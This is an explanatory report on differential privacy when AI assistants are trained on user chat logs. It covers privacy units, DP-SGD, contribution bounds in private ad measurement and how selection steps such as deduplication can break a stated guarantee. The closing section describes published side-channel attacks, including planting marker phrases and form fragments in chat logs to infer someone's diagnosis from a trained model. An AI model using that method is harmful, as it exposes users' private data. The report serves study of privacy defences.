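# User-level or event-level privacy when training AI assistants on their conversation logs

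## What does differential privacy promise when a model is trained on chat logs?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about its input data. An algorithm has this guarantee if its output follows almost the same distribution whether or not the data includes any one particular unit. Computer scientists devised DP for databases, where the output is a count or an average. In machine learning, the output is a trained model, and the data can include people's conversations with an AI assistant.

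The guarantee depends on two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and on what counts as one unit of data. For an assistant's logs, the unit might be one conversation or everything one person has ever typed. The same ε and δ can give people very different protection depending on which unit the developer chooses.

### What the logs hold and who trains on them

The smallest piece of a chat log is the token, which Meta describes, for text, as a word or part of a word. Tokens make up turns, each of which is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. The turns in one thread make up a conversation. A session is a period of continuous use, which may include several conversations or end partway through one. An account usually holds one person's conversations, but some people have two accounts, some families share one, and some people use an assistant without signing in.

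Logs also contain data that nobody typed. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, pages shared from the browser, transcripts of spoken exchanges and "model thinking steps" among the data collected. Feedback can include much more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who rates one reply may share the entire conversation, even after opting out of training. At Google, a user who sends feedback may share the last 24 hours of chats, even with the "Keep activity" setting off.

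OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all state that they train on consumer conversations, subject to various settings. OpenAI says it improves ChatGPT by further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out. It excludes Temporary Chats and, by default, business customers' data. Google uses saved Gemini activity for purposes that include "training generative AI models", and excludes temporary chats. Anthropic trains on Claude chats and coding sessions if the user's settings allow it, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that since September 2025 the terms have permitted training unless the user disables the setting; before that, the user had to enable it. Meta may train on the messages that people choose to share with its AI features, as it clarified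 in a March 2026 update to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a standard template that includes whether they trained on user interactions, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Anthropic answered "Yes" for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with Gemini Apps as training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "No" for interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with other products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The "No" is less surprising given that OpenAI dated the form one day before it put the model on the European market.

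The four companies don't mention differential privacy in the passages where they describe this training. A company could use it without announcing it, but users can hardly rely on a guarantee without being told its ε, δ and unit. The European template has no question about differential privacy, but it does have an optional field for other information about data processing, which OpenAI filled with "N/A" and Anthropic with "Not applicable".

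The companies describe other measures. Anthropic de-links chats from the user's ID before using them, and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. OpenAI filters training data to reduce personal information, and Meta de-identifies certain data and removes duplicates. These steps probably help. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google researchers, notes that removing duplicates can effectively reduce how much a model memorises. But a filter catches only what its designers thought to look for. A conversation in which someone names her street, employer and diagnosis still identifies her after the company unlinks it from her email address. DP limits what the model can reveal about a unit, regardless of what the unit contains or what the attacker already knows.

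At least one of the four companies, Google, has expertise in private training. Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, mention advertisement modelling and synthetic data generation among the uses Google has studied. Their experiments used two public research datasets, one of Stack Overflow posts and one of news articles.

### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. Ponomareva and colleagues call such datasets neighbours; other writers call them adjacent. Let A be a training algorithm that makes some random choices, so that running it twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set S of possible outputs,

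P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can represent any property of the trained model that an attacker might care about. For example, it could contain all models that complete a certain sentence about a certain person with the word "epilepsy". Because D and D′ can be swapped, the inequality limits how much one record can raise or lower the probability that training produces such a model.

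Ignoring δ, the factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. So with ε = 1, an outcome that had a 1 per cent chance without the record has at most a 2.7 per cent chance with it. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can learn. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular record was in the training data, then with ε = 1 their confidence can rise to at most 73 per cent, however they examine the model. With ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the same attacker could in principle become almost certain.

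That last figure matters because, Ponomareva and colleagues report, people who publish database statistics typically keep ε below 1, while people who train deep networks usually accept values up to 10. The researchers see advantages in training with any finite guarantee, even a weak one, and observe that DP methods can make models more robust to practical attacks. The bound describes the worst case over all datasets and all attackers, and real attacks may well be less successful. Still, at ε = 10 the formula alone gives little reassurance, so one has to rely on experience with attacks.

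The second number, δ, is a small extra allowance that should be well below one divided by the number of records. For example, an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With ten million conversations and a δ of one in ten million, it would publish one conversation word for word on average. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the Gaussian noise used in private training does not fail in this catastrophic way. When its privacy loss exceeds the stated ε, a somewhat looser bound still holds.

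DP still allows people to infer private facts from general patterns. A model can learn from the logs that a certain drug often causes insomnia, and anyone who knows that a neighbour takes the drug can then guess that the neighbour sleeps badly. The guess would be just as good if the neighbour had never used the assistant, so DP does not count it as a leak. DP also does not determine whether users agreed to the training or who may read the raw logs. Human reviewers at Google read a subset of Gemini chats, and adding noise during training does not change what they see.

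### No unit, no guarantee

The definition depends on what counts as "a single extra record". The adjacency relation specifies which pairs of datasets count as adjacent, and the privacy unit is the data by which two adjacent datasets differ. Without them, "ε = 1" is incomplete, like a speed limit of 50 without a unit.

Ponomareva and colleagues introduce differential privacy with a table of hospital admissions in which each row holds one patient's details, so hiding a row hides a patient. The example makes it easy to overlook the unit of privacy, because in a real admissions table someone admitted three times has three rows. If adjacent datasets differ by one row, the guarantee hides each stay but does not directly cover the patient. Ponomareva and colleagues go on to say that a "record" may be one training example or all the data from a user, and they suggest the latter may be preferable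 where one user can contribute many examples. They think the choice is especially hard for text, and cite a 2022 argument by Brown and colleagues that neither differential privacy nor data cleaning fully matches what people expect when they write something down, partly because a suitable unit is so difficult to find.

The unit determines how much noise an algorithm has to add, because the noise scales with sensitivity, the largest change that swapping D for an adjacent D′ can make to the quantity being computed. Suppose a company wants to publish the number of conversations that mention migraine. The sensitivity is 1 if the unit is a conversation. If the unit is a user, and each user may contribute at most forty conversations, the sensitivity is 40 and the same ε requires forty times as much noise. Without a cap on each user's conversations, the sensitivity is unbounded and no finite amount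 of noise would be enough.

Two further properties make the definition workable for something as complicated as a language model. The first is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to the output can weaken the guarantee unless they use the data again. If the guarantee holds for the trained weights, it also holds for the model's replies, a compressed copy of the model, and a version that the developer fine-tunes further on public text. It does not cover an assistant's memory feature, because that feature uses the data again. Gemini, for example, can draw on a user's stored chats to personalise its answers.

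The other property, composition, works against the developer because each computation on the same data uses up some privacy. The simplest rule is to add the parameters, so an (ε₁, δ₁) release and an (ε₂, δ₂) release together are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Training a model takes thousands of small computations, so this rule gives a large total. Two thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each would come to 20. A tighter theorem, advanced composition, brings the same steps to about 2.6 while adding one millionth to δ, and the accounting methods that developers now use give even tighter bounds. The total must also include less visible uses of the data. Ponomareva and colleagues complain that many academic papers skip this, and they name the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the tuning of training settings among the parts that need adjusting or accounting for.

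### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. At each step, SGD takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list with one number for every model parameter. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction to an example's gradient makes the model predict that example better, so SGD moves them opposite to the average gradient. DP-SGD changes this step as follows.

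1. Sample a batch at random, including each example in the dataset independently with some small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a fixed length C: if g is longer than C, scale it down to length C; if it is shorter, leave it alone. In symbols, replace g by g · min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σC.
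5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters with the result, just as in ordinary training.

Clipping with a threshold of C = 1 scales a gradient of length 5 down to length 1 and leaves a gradient of length 0.3 unchanged. It tends to shrink gradients most for text that the model predicts badly, and the model often predicts unusual personal details badly.

The third step, clipping, sets the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the sum of the gradients. The fourth step needs this limit to scale the noise. A raw gradient can be arbitrarily long, so without clipping a single unusual example could change the model by any amount. After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so the ratio of the noise to the largest possible contribution is σ, the noise multiplier, whatever value of C the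 developer picked. An accounting program calculates ε for a chosen δ from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee because a given example is left out of most steps, and the developer keeps the contents of the batches secret, so an attacker cannot tell which steps used it.

The noise added during training can be much larger than the gradient. Ganesh and Charles fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters. If a model of that size is trained with σ = 1, C = 1 and a batch of 1,000 examples, the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, while the noise, spread over 350 million coordinates, has a length of about 19. Training can still succeed because the noise has a new random direction at each step and partly cancels over many steps, but progress is slow. With a batch of 100,000, the length of the noise falls to about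 0.19. For this reason, Ponomareva and colleagues think developers should usually ask how much data and computation they need to get both reasonable privacy and a useful model, rather than whether DP will work for their model.

The five steps of DP-SGD work with any definition of an "example", and the guarantee covers whatever unit is clipped. If the developer loads each conversation as one example, the guarantee covers one conversation. If the developer's software first cuts long conversations into pieces and clips each piece separately, the guarantee covers one piece. A user with forty conversations in the data contributes at least forty separately clipped gradients, so if one batch contained all forty conversations, that user could shift its summed gradient by up to 40C when each conversation is one example. To protect the whole user, the developer has to limit the user's total influence,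 either by adding more noise to ordinary DP-SGD or by sampling and clipping users instead of examples.

### Event-level and user-level

The names for these two choices go back to *Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2010), by Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor, Toniann Pitassi and Guy Rothblum. Earlier work had mostly assumed a fixed dataset and a single release, but this paper studied data that keeps arriving, as in tracking search trends or the incidence of influenza. It reduced such tasks to a counter that publishes a running total after every time step. The same person may appear in such a stream many times. Under event-level privacy, two streams are adjacent if they differ in a single event, while under user-level privacy they are adjacent if they differ in all of one person's events, however many there are.

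For event-level privacy, they built a counter whose error grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the stream's length. User-level privacy is harder here because someone who can act at every time step might account for a large part of the total, and noise big enough to hide that person could swamp the count. Ordinary DP-SGD provides example-level DP, which is event-level privacy where the event is one training example.

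Chat logs are streams of this kind because people add to them for years. Suppose an assistant's developer trains with DP-SGD, treats each conversation as one example, and reports ε = 1. One user, worried by a tremor, asks about Parkinson's disease in only one conversation. Another has had the disease for a while and mentions it in forty conversations, about medication, travel insurance and how to tell the children.

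For the first user, the adjacent dataset is one in which she never raised the subject. The released model is nearly as likely to have come from that dataset as from the real one, so an attacker learns little about whether she asked. For the second user, removing one conversation leaves thirty-nine. The guarantee hides whether he asked about travel insurance on a particular day, but it gives much weaker protection to the fact that he has Parkinson's disease, because all forty conversations share that fact and the bound for forty conversations together is much weaker than the bound for one.

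When the unit is the user, the adjacent dataset lacks all forty, so ε = 1 gives him the same guarantee it already gave her. But Ganesh and Charles write that learning with user-level DP is "strictly harder" and takes significantly more noise than example-level DP, and that the problem grows with the size of the model.

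## How does private ad measurement decide what to protect and how much to count?

Online advertising has several possible privacy units between a single event and a whole user, because its records involve a person, a website that shows ads and an advertiser. The advertiser wants to know which websites' ads lead to sales. That requires connecting what a person saw on one site with what they did on another, and a record of such connections comes close to a browsing history.

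In *Differentially Private Ad Conversion Measurement*, Delaney, Ilvento and colleagues at Google (2024) worked out how to publish these sales figures with DP. They observed that most browser makers' proposals aimed at DP but lacked a formal account of it covering every step from the raw events to the published numbers. Their account separates three questions that people often treat as one: whose data the guarantee hides, how much of it the system counts, and when the system discards the rest.

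### Ads, purchases and credit

An impression is a user's view of or click on an ad on a publisher's site, where a publisher is any website that shows ads. A conversion is something the advertiser wants the user to do on the advertiser's site, such as buying a product, signing up for a newsletter or putting an item in the basket. The record of each impression or conversion includes the time, the user and the advertiser, and an impression record also includes the publisher.

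People often see several ads before they buy, so the system needs an attribution rule to divide the credit for a conversion among the advertiser's ads that the user saw earlier. For example, if someone sees a shop's ads on four publishers, at equal intervals, and then buys something, the rule divides the credit for that purchase among the four ads.

- Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to the fourth ad.
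- First-touch attribution gives all the credit to the first ad.
- Uniform attribution gives each ad a quarter.
- Exponential time decay gives more credit to recent ads. If the weight halves with each interval, the four ads get about 7, 13, 27 and 53 per cent.
- U-shaped attribution gives 40 per cent each to the first and last ads and splits the remaining 20 per cent among those in the middle.

The result, which Delaney and colleagues call the attributed dataset, is a list of impressions paired with conversions, along with the credit that links each pair. An advertising technology company can then ask, for example, how many of a shop's conversions came from ads on a certain news site in the UK. A trusted party, which might be the browser, an outside organisation or a cryptographic protocol, holds the raw events and computes the answer. It adds noise before releasing the answer, and the privacy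 guarantee applies to this noisy version.

The order of these steps causes the difficulty. The privacy unit is a set of raw events, but the system adds noise to numbers it computes after attribution. The attribution rule can turn a small change in what one person saw into a large change in which ads get credit.

### Six possible units

Delaney and colleagues consider six adjacency relations. The sign × means "each combination of", so under user × advertiser, Alice forms a separate unit with each shop.

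| Adjacency relation | What two adjacent datasets may differ by |
|---|---|
| Impression | One impression |
| Conversion | One conversion |
| User × publisher | All ads that one user saw on one publisher |
| User × advertiser | All of one advertiser's ads that one user saw, and all of that user's conversions with that advertiser |
| User × publisher × advertiser | All of one advertiser's ads that one user saw on one publisher |
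| User | All impressions and conversions of one user |

Impression and conversion are event-level units, and the last row is user-level. The other three relations protect part of what a person did. The user × advertiser unit includes conversions because a purchase from a shop concerns only that shop, but the user × publisher unit excludes them because ads on several publishers may have preceded the same purchase.

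The choice of unit depends on who might learn what. If the advertiser is an addiction clinic, user × advertiser stops a news site's advertising partner from learning that a reader later visited the clinic's website. User × publisher stops the clinic's advertising partner from learning what the clinic's visitors did on the news site. User × advertiser does not necessarily hide what someone could infer by combining a person's dealings with many advertisers. Designers also often limit the unit to a period of time, such as one user's data for one week.

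### Bound, scope and enforcement point

One ad can lead to any number of purchases, and one person can see any number of ads, so the system has to cap contributions, as the migraine count did. It sets a bound r, a positive whole number, and discards any contributions beyond it.

The contribution-bounding scope is the set of records that share one contribution bound. If r = 2 and the scope is user × advertiser, each user can contribute up to two conversions per advertiser. If the scope is the user, each user can contribute up to two conversions in total. The adjacency relation defines what the guarantee hides, while the scope determines which data the system discards. Delaney and colleagues always use the same unit for both, which they consider the natural choice. They leave open what happens when the two differ, for example when all of a user's data shares one bound but the guarantee covers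 one advertiser at a time.

The enforcement point is the stage at which the system applies the bound. If the system applies it after attribution, it runs the attribution rule on all the data, then drops the pairs that exceed the bound. It does not credit a dropped pair's conversion to another ad. If the system applies the bound before attribution, it considers an ad for credit only if the ad's scope has some of its bound left.

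Delaney and colleagues illustrate this with one user who sees five ads, i₁ to i₅, and converts five times, c₁ to c₅. The first four conversions are with one advertiser and the fifth is with another. Under last-touch attribution, c₁, c₂ and c₃ go to ad i₂, c₄ goes to i₄ and c₅ goes to i₅. With a bound of 2, they obtain these results:

| Scope | Pairs left if enforced after attribution | Pairs left if enforced before attribution |
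|---|---|---|
| Impression | (i₂, c₁), (i₂, c₂), (i₄, c₄), (i₅, c₅) | All five pairs |
| User × advertiser | (i₂, c₁), (i₂, c₂), (i₅, c₅) | (i₅, c₅) |
| User | (i₂, c₁), (i₂, c₂) | None |

When enforcement comes after attribution, a system with a bound for each impression drops c₃, because i₂ already has two conversions. With a bound for each user and advertiser, it also drops c₄, because c₁ and c₂ already reach the bound for that advertiser. With one bound for the whole user, it drops c₅ as well, even though c₅ is the user's only conversion with the other advertiser.

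In the example where the bound is enforced before attribution, each impression and each conversion uses one unit of the bound. The ads i₁ and i₂ exhaust the first advertiser's bound of 2 before the user has bought anything, so none of the four conversions with that advertiser counts. The second advertiser's one conversion counts, because i₅ and c₅ use only two units. If a single bound of 2 covers all of the user's activity, i₁ and i₂ exhaust it and no conversions count for either advertiser.

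The paper's proofs rely on a formal algorithm for enforcement before attribution that is less severe than this example. At each conversion, it counts one unit against every scope with at least one eligible ad, however many ads that scope contains. For the same five conversions, it leaves three pairs for user × advertiser and two for user, the same as enforcement after attribution.

Early enforcement still loses data in other cases, because the algorithm also counts purchases against the bounds of scopes whose ads get no credit. Suppose the scope is user × publisher × advertiser and the bound is 2. Someone sees a shop's ad on site A, then another on site B, and buys twice. Last-touch attribution credits both purchases to B, but the algorithm counts them against A's bound as well. If the same person then clicks a new ad on A and buys again, A has already reached its bound, so the third purchase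 goes uncounted. Late enforcement, which applies the bound after attribution, would have credited that purchase to A. Delaney and colleagues give this as their main reason for considering late enforcement.

### When does the bound limit the noise?

A bound is useful only if it limits how much one privacy unit can change the attributed dataset. To measure this change, Delaney and colleagues add up the absolute differences in credit over all pairs of impressions and conversions. If all the credit for a conversion moves from one ad to another, the total is 2, because one ad loses 1 and the other gains 1.

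A configuration is a combination of attribution rule, adjacency relation, scope and enforcement point. It is valid if there is a constant C₀ such that, for every bound r, any two adjacent datasets produce attributed datasets that are at most C₀·r apart. The constant must not depend on the number of publishers or advertisers.

Given a valid configuration, the right amount of noise follows in three steps.

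1. One privacy unit changes the attributed dataset by at most C₀·r.
2. The analyst asks for some statistic f. Its sensitivity, Δ(f), is the most that f can change when the attributed dataset changes by 1. The statistic therefore changes by at most C₀·r·Δ(f).
3. The system adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale C₀·r·Δ(f)/ε to each number it releases. By a standard theorem, the result is ε-differentially private, with no need for a δ.

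Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, and its average size equals its scale. For a count of conversions, Δ(f) = 1, even if the analyst splits the count by publisher or region. With r = 2, C₀ = 1 and ε = 1, the published count is off by 2 on average, which hardly matters to an advertiser with thousands of sales. For total revenue with each purchase capped at 100 dollars, Δ(f) = 100 and the average error is 200 dollars.

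In an invalid configuration, the change that one unit can cause grows with the number of publishers or advertisers, even though the system enforces the bound. Nobody knows in advance how many of them will show ads to a given person, so no fixed amount of noise covers every case. Delaney and colleagues also prove a converse, that releasing the entire attributed dataset with Laplace noise of scale C₀·r/ε is ε-differentially private only if the configuration is valid with that C₀.

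### How removing one publisher can change everything

The paper's proof of Theorem 3 shows how a bound can fail. It covers last-touch attribution under the user × publisher × advertiser relation, with a bound of 1 enforced after attribution. Each publisher can therefore keep credit for at most one of a given user's conversions with a given advertiser.

In one example, a user sees a single advertiser's ads on p publishers, P₁ to Pₚ. She sees an ad on P₁, then one on Pₚ, and buys. She then does the same with P₂ in place of P₁, and so on up to Pₚ₋₁. She makes p − 1 purchases in total, each just after seeing an ad on Pₚ.

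1. With all the ads in the dataset, last-touch attribution credits every purchase to Pₚ. The other publishers get nothing.
2. The system then applies the bound. It keeps one of Pₚ's conversions and drops the rest.
3. Now remove all of Pₚ's ads. The two datasets are adjacent, because they differ only in one advertiser's ads to one user on one publisher.
4. The last ad before the first purchase is now on P₁, the last ad before the second purchase is on P₂, and so on. Each of the other p − 1 publishers gets credit for one purchase.
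5. Each of those publishers has its own bound of 1, so the system keeps all p − 1 conversions.

Removing one publisher changes p − 1 credits from 0 to 1, so the distance between the attributed datasets is at least p − 1. This exceeds any constant once p is large enough.

With a hundred publishers, the total number of attributed conversions is 1 when the data includes Pₚ's ads and 99 when it does not. Suppose a designer wrongly assumes that C₀ = 2 and adds noise of scale 2 to get ε = 1. The true ε for that total is then 49. The noise will usually shift the total by a few conversions, so anyone who knows the rest of the data can tell whether this user saw the ads on Pₚ.

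First-touch attribution avoids the problem. If Pₚ had shown the earliest ad, removing its ads would pass all the credit to a single publisher, the one that showed the earliest remaining ad. That publisher can keep at most r conversions. Pₚ loses at most r and the other publisher gains at most r, so the distance is at most 2r.

### Which configurations are valid?

Delaney and colleagues classify every combination of their relations and the common attribution rules. The results below apply when the system enforces the bound after attribution.

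| Adjacency relation and scope | Last-touch | First-touch | Uniform, time decay, U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Conversion | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| User × publisher | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| User × advertiser | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| User × publisher × advertiser | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| User | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The conversion relation needs no bound, because the credit for each conversion totals exactly 1. The user and user × advertiser relations are valid because they keep every conversion in the same unit as all the ads that could receive credit for it. Removing a unit also removes its conversions, so none of their credit can shift to ads in other units.

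Theorem 2 shows that first-touch attribution is valid with C₀ = 2 under the impression relation. Removing an ad changes the attribution only if it was the user's first for that advertiser, in which case it loses at most r conversions and the next ad gains at most r. Last-touch attribution has the same constant because a removed ad's conversions all pass to the ad just before it.

Rules that split the credit behave differently. Under uniform attribution, an early ad takes a share of every later purchase, so removing it raises the share of all the other ads. Delaney and colleagues construct a case with p ads and a bound of 1 in which removing the first ad changes the attributed dataset by at least 2·ln(p/2). This minimum change grows slowly, reaching about 12 with a thousand ads, but it has no limit. One sentence in the paper mistakenly calls the uniform, time-decay and U-shaped rules valid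 for the impression relation, but the paper's theorems prove all three invalid.

Theorem 1 rules out the user × publisher relation for every attribution rule. The proof uses p publishers, with a separate advertiser for each pair of them. One user sees each advertiser's ad once on each publisher in the pair, then buys from that advertiser. This gives p(p − 1)/2 purchases, so under any rule at least one publisher, P, must receive a total credit of at least (p − 1)/2. Now suppose that only the p − 1 advertisers that advertise on P remain. The other publishers then have at most (p − 1)/2 credits between them. If P's ads are removed, each of these publishers has the only ad for its purchase and receives full credit. Their combined credit rises to p − 1, and a bound of 1 for each publisher does not prevent this.

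The researchers were surprised that the user × publisher relation never works, while the narrower user × publisher × advertiser relation works for first-touch attribution. A larger privacy unit protects more, but it also lets more data change at once. When a publisher's ads for many advertisers are removed together, credit for each advertiser's conversions can move to a different site.

Enforcing the bounds before attribution is valid for every relation and every rule (Theorem 5). The system counts a conversion against each scope that has an eligible ad, whichever ad wins, so removing one publisher doesn't change the other publishers' remaining bounds. The removal can change only the conversions counted against that publisher, and there are at most r of these.

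Delaney and colleagues give the constant as C₀ = 1 here, but their definition of distance seems to require 2 when the unit is an impression or a publisher. Suppose a user sees an ad on publisher A, then one on publisher B, and buys once. Under last-touch attribution, removing B's ad moves a credit of 1 from B to A, a total change of 2. The configuration is still valid, but a system that scaled its noise with C₀ = 1 could have twice the ε it reported.

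### Reasons for and against each unit

Protecting each conversion separately is simple and works with every attribution rule, but the protection weakens each time the same person converts again. One person can easily produce dozens of conversions, because advertisers may count page views, sign-ups and full baskets as well as purchases.

Protecting the whole user avoids this weakness and is valid for every rule. In practice, though, all publishers and advertisers have to share one bound for each person, so a few busy sites can use it up and leave nothing for the others. A publisher could do this deliberately by showing someone a large number of ads, which Delaney and colleagues call a "crowding out" attack. When competing companies use the same system, the choice of what to protect affects which companies get useful statistics as well as how much privacy people have.

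User × advertiser looks like the best compromise among the six. It covers all of a person's dealings with one advertiser, works with every attribution rule, and gives each advertiser a separate bound, but it gives less protection to a person's combined activity across advertisers. The researchers do not choose a single best option. They conclude that a system that must support all the common attribution rules should either enforce the bound before attribution or use the conversion, user × advertiser, or user relation.

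The paper also says that the same framework could support training a model with DP-SGD to predict conversions, using Gaussian noise and a different measure of distance, but that changing the measure may change which configurations are valid. The table above therefore does not automatically apply to model training.

### What happened to the browser systems

Delaney and colleagues wrote when Google was planning to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. These cookies let companies follow people across websites, and several firms were designing private replacements. Google's was the Attribution Reporting API, which let websites measure conversions through the browser and applied its limits and noise after attribution. According to the classification, such a system can protect single impressions from end to end under first-touch or last-touch attribution, but the guarantee may fail under rules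 that split credit among impressions.

Google then decided to keep third-party cookies. Citing low adoption, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that the company would retire the Attribution Reporting API on Chrome and Android, along with several related technologies. A month later, Lin (2025) reported in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that about 20 per cent of page loads used the API, because a small number of advertising scripts that used it were present on many sites. The share was still 19.7 per cent in June 2026, when Lin proposed removing the code in stages. By November 2026, Google had listed the API as removed from Chrome and scheduled for phase-out on Android.

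Mozilla and Meta designed Interoperable Private Attribution, and Apple built Private Click Measurement for Safari. Both informed a later common standard, according to *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025), a notice that Chrome's developers planned to build a trial version of that standard. Mozilla also added an experimental attribution feature to Firefox 128 to help shape the standard, but never activated it and later removed it, according to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*.

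*Attribution Level 1* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, is still a draft. It builds on an idea from Luke Winstrom, and Delaney and colleagues had listed his proposal for Apple among the newest. The draft's privacy unit combines one browser profile, one site that measures conversions, and one week. The nearest of the six relations is user × advertiser, but the draft protects only the impressions, and a person who uses two browsers counts as two people.

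The draft also gives each browser a much larger privacy budget that all sites share. It guards against sites that recognise the same person, for instance by email address, and pool what they have learned. Because many sites draw on this budget, W3C sets it too high to protect people meaningfully on its own and relies mainly on the separate budget for each site. But the formal guarantee for those separate budgets assumes that no site's data depends on what other sites have already measured, and that one site's requests never affect the reports another receives. W3C concedes that neither assumption can hold in practice. For example, an advertiser that learns which ads work will change its ads, and some people will then buy from it instead of from a competitor.

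## Which parts of the ad-measurement scheme carry over to training on chat logs?

Most of the vocabulary carries over. A chat log, like a record of ads and purchases, holds many events for each person, and software processes those events before adding noise. Delaney and colleagues do not make the comparison below, which is original to this report.

| Ad measurement | Training on chat logs |
|---|---|
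| Impression or conversion | Turn or conversation |
| User × advertiser | User × workspace, or user × app |
| User | User |
| Attribution rule | Selection steps: filtering, removing duplicates, choosing examples |
| Attributed dataset | Training set |
| At most r credited conversions per scope | At most r training examples per scope |
| Enforcement before or after attribution | Enforcement before or after selection |
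| Laplace noise on one count | Gaussian noise on thousands of gradient sums |

A workspace is an area of an assistant that keeps conversations for one project or employer separate from the rest. An app is one of several products that share a login, such as a chat window or a coding tool.

The row on attribution matters most. Developers select training conversations by dropping spam and broken ones, removing repeated text, and picking the examples that seem most useful. At any of these steps, whether one person's conversations are included can depend on what other people wrote. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD starts only after this selection.

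### Validity for a training set

A configuration for training combines the selection steps, an adjacency relation, a scope and an enforcement point. It is valid if there is a constant C₀ such that, for every bound r, any two adjacent logs give training sets that differ in at most C₀·r examples, counting those that appear in only one set. As with ads, C₀ must not depend on the size of the data, which here means the number of users and conversations.

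The noise is then set much as it was for ads. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so one unit of the raw logs can shift the gradient sum at any step by at most C₀·r·C, or 20C when r = 10 and C₀ = 2. With an invalid configuration, the shift has no fixed limit.

### How Alice can keep other people out

In ad measurement, user-level adjacency is always valid because attribution handles each user separately, so nothing Alice sees or buys affects the credit for Bob's purchases. Selection steps on chat logs often compare users, which can make user-level adjacency invalid.

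Suppose Alice was the first to send p popular prompts, and p other users each sent a different one of them later. The developer removes duplicates, keeping the first copy of each prompt, and then caps every user at one example.

1. With Alice in the logs, all the first copies are hers. Removing duplicates keeps her p copies and deletes everyone else's.
2. The cap then reduces Alice to one example. The other users have nothing left, so the training set gets one example from the whole group.
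3. Without Alice, each of the other users has the first copy of a prompt, so all p copies survive.
4. Each of these users has only one example, so the cap removes nothing and the training set gets p examples.

Removing Alice deletes one example and admits p new ones, one of which repeats her prompt, usually with a different reply from the assistant. With p = 1,000 prompts, 1,001 examples change, even though nobody exceeds the cap. No constant C₀ covers every p, so the configuration is invalid. Last-touch attribution failed in the same way when one publisher's credit passed to many others.

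Now suppose the developer applies the cap first. Alice keeps one prompt, and each of the others keeps theirs. Her prompt can cause at most one other person's copy to be removed as a duplicate. If she leaves, her example goes and that copy comes back, so at most 2 examples change. With a cap of r, at most 2r examples change, so the configuration is valid with C₀ = 2. The cap must pick each user's examples without looking at anyone else's, for instance at random.

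This order wastes some data, as early enforcement did for ads. A user whose one allowed example is a duplicate contributes nothing, even if their other conversations are unique.

Capping first helps only if each later step limits the effect of a single record. The limits for some common steps follow from the same kind of reasoning:

| Selection step after the cap | Most examples that removing one record can change |
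|---|---|
| Drop records that match a fixed rule | 1 |
| Remove exact duplicates, deleting every copy | 1 |
| Remove exact duplicates, keeping the first copy | 2 |
| Keep the m best records, scoring each one separately | 2 |
| Remove near-duplicates | No fixed limit |

When steps run in sequence, their limits multiply. If a developer removes exact duplicates, keeping the first copy of each, and then takes the m best records, one record can change up to four examples.

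### When a stated ε of 1 was really above 7

When software removes near-duplicates, one record can affect any number of others. A record can resemble hundreds of others that do not resemble each other. The software may delete all of those others as duplicates if the record is present, but it keeps them all if the record is absent.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested this on small labelled photographs. They picked one photograph and made 256 altered images, each similar enough to count as a duplicate of the original but not of the others. They ran a popular duplicate-removal tool with its default settings, then trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some with the original photograph in the collected data and some without. Including the original changed 256 training examples.

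The researchers then tried to tell from each model whether it had been trained on the altered images. The success rate of such an attack gives a minimum for the true ε. When the accounting for DP-SGD gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. Because the definition limits a ratio of probabilities to a factor of e^ε, the increase from 1 to at least 7.5 raises that factor from 2.7 to at least 1,800.

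The accounting was correct. DP-SGD protected every example it received, but the promised guarantee was for the data as collected, before the tool removed anything.

The altered images were artificial, and ordinary logs will rarely contain such a pattern by chance. But a DP guarantee is supposed to hold for every possible dataset, and anyone with an account can add text to a chat log. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe an attack on text that works when the developer deletes any long string of tokens that appears twice. The attacker knows the wording of someone's medical form but not the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker picks a different pair of marker phrases and submits overlapping fragments of the form, each placed between those two phrases. If the diagnosis is right, the software deletes the fragments and leaves the two markers side by side. A model trained on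 the result will assign that pair a higher probability than the pairs for the wrong diagnoses.

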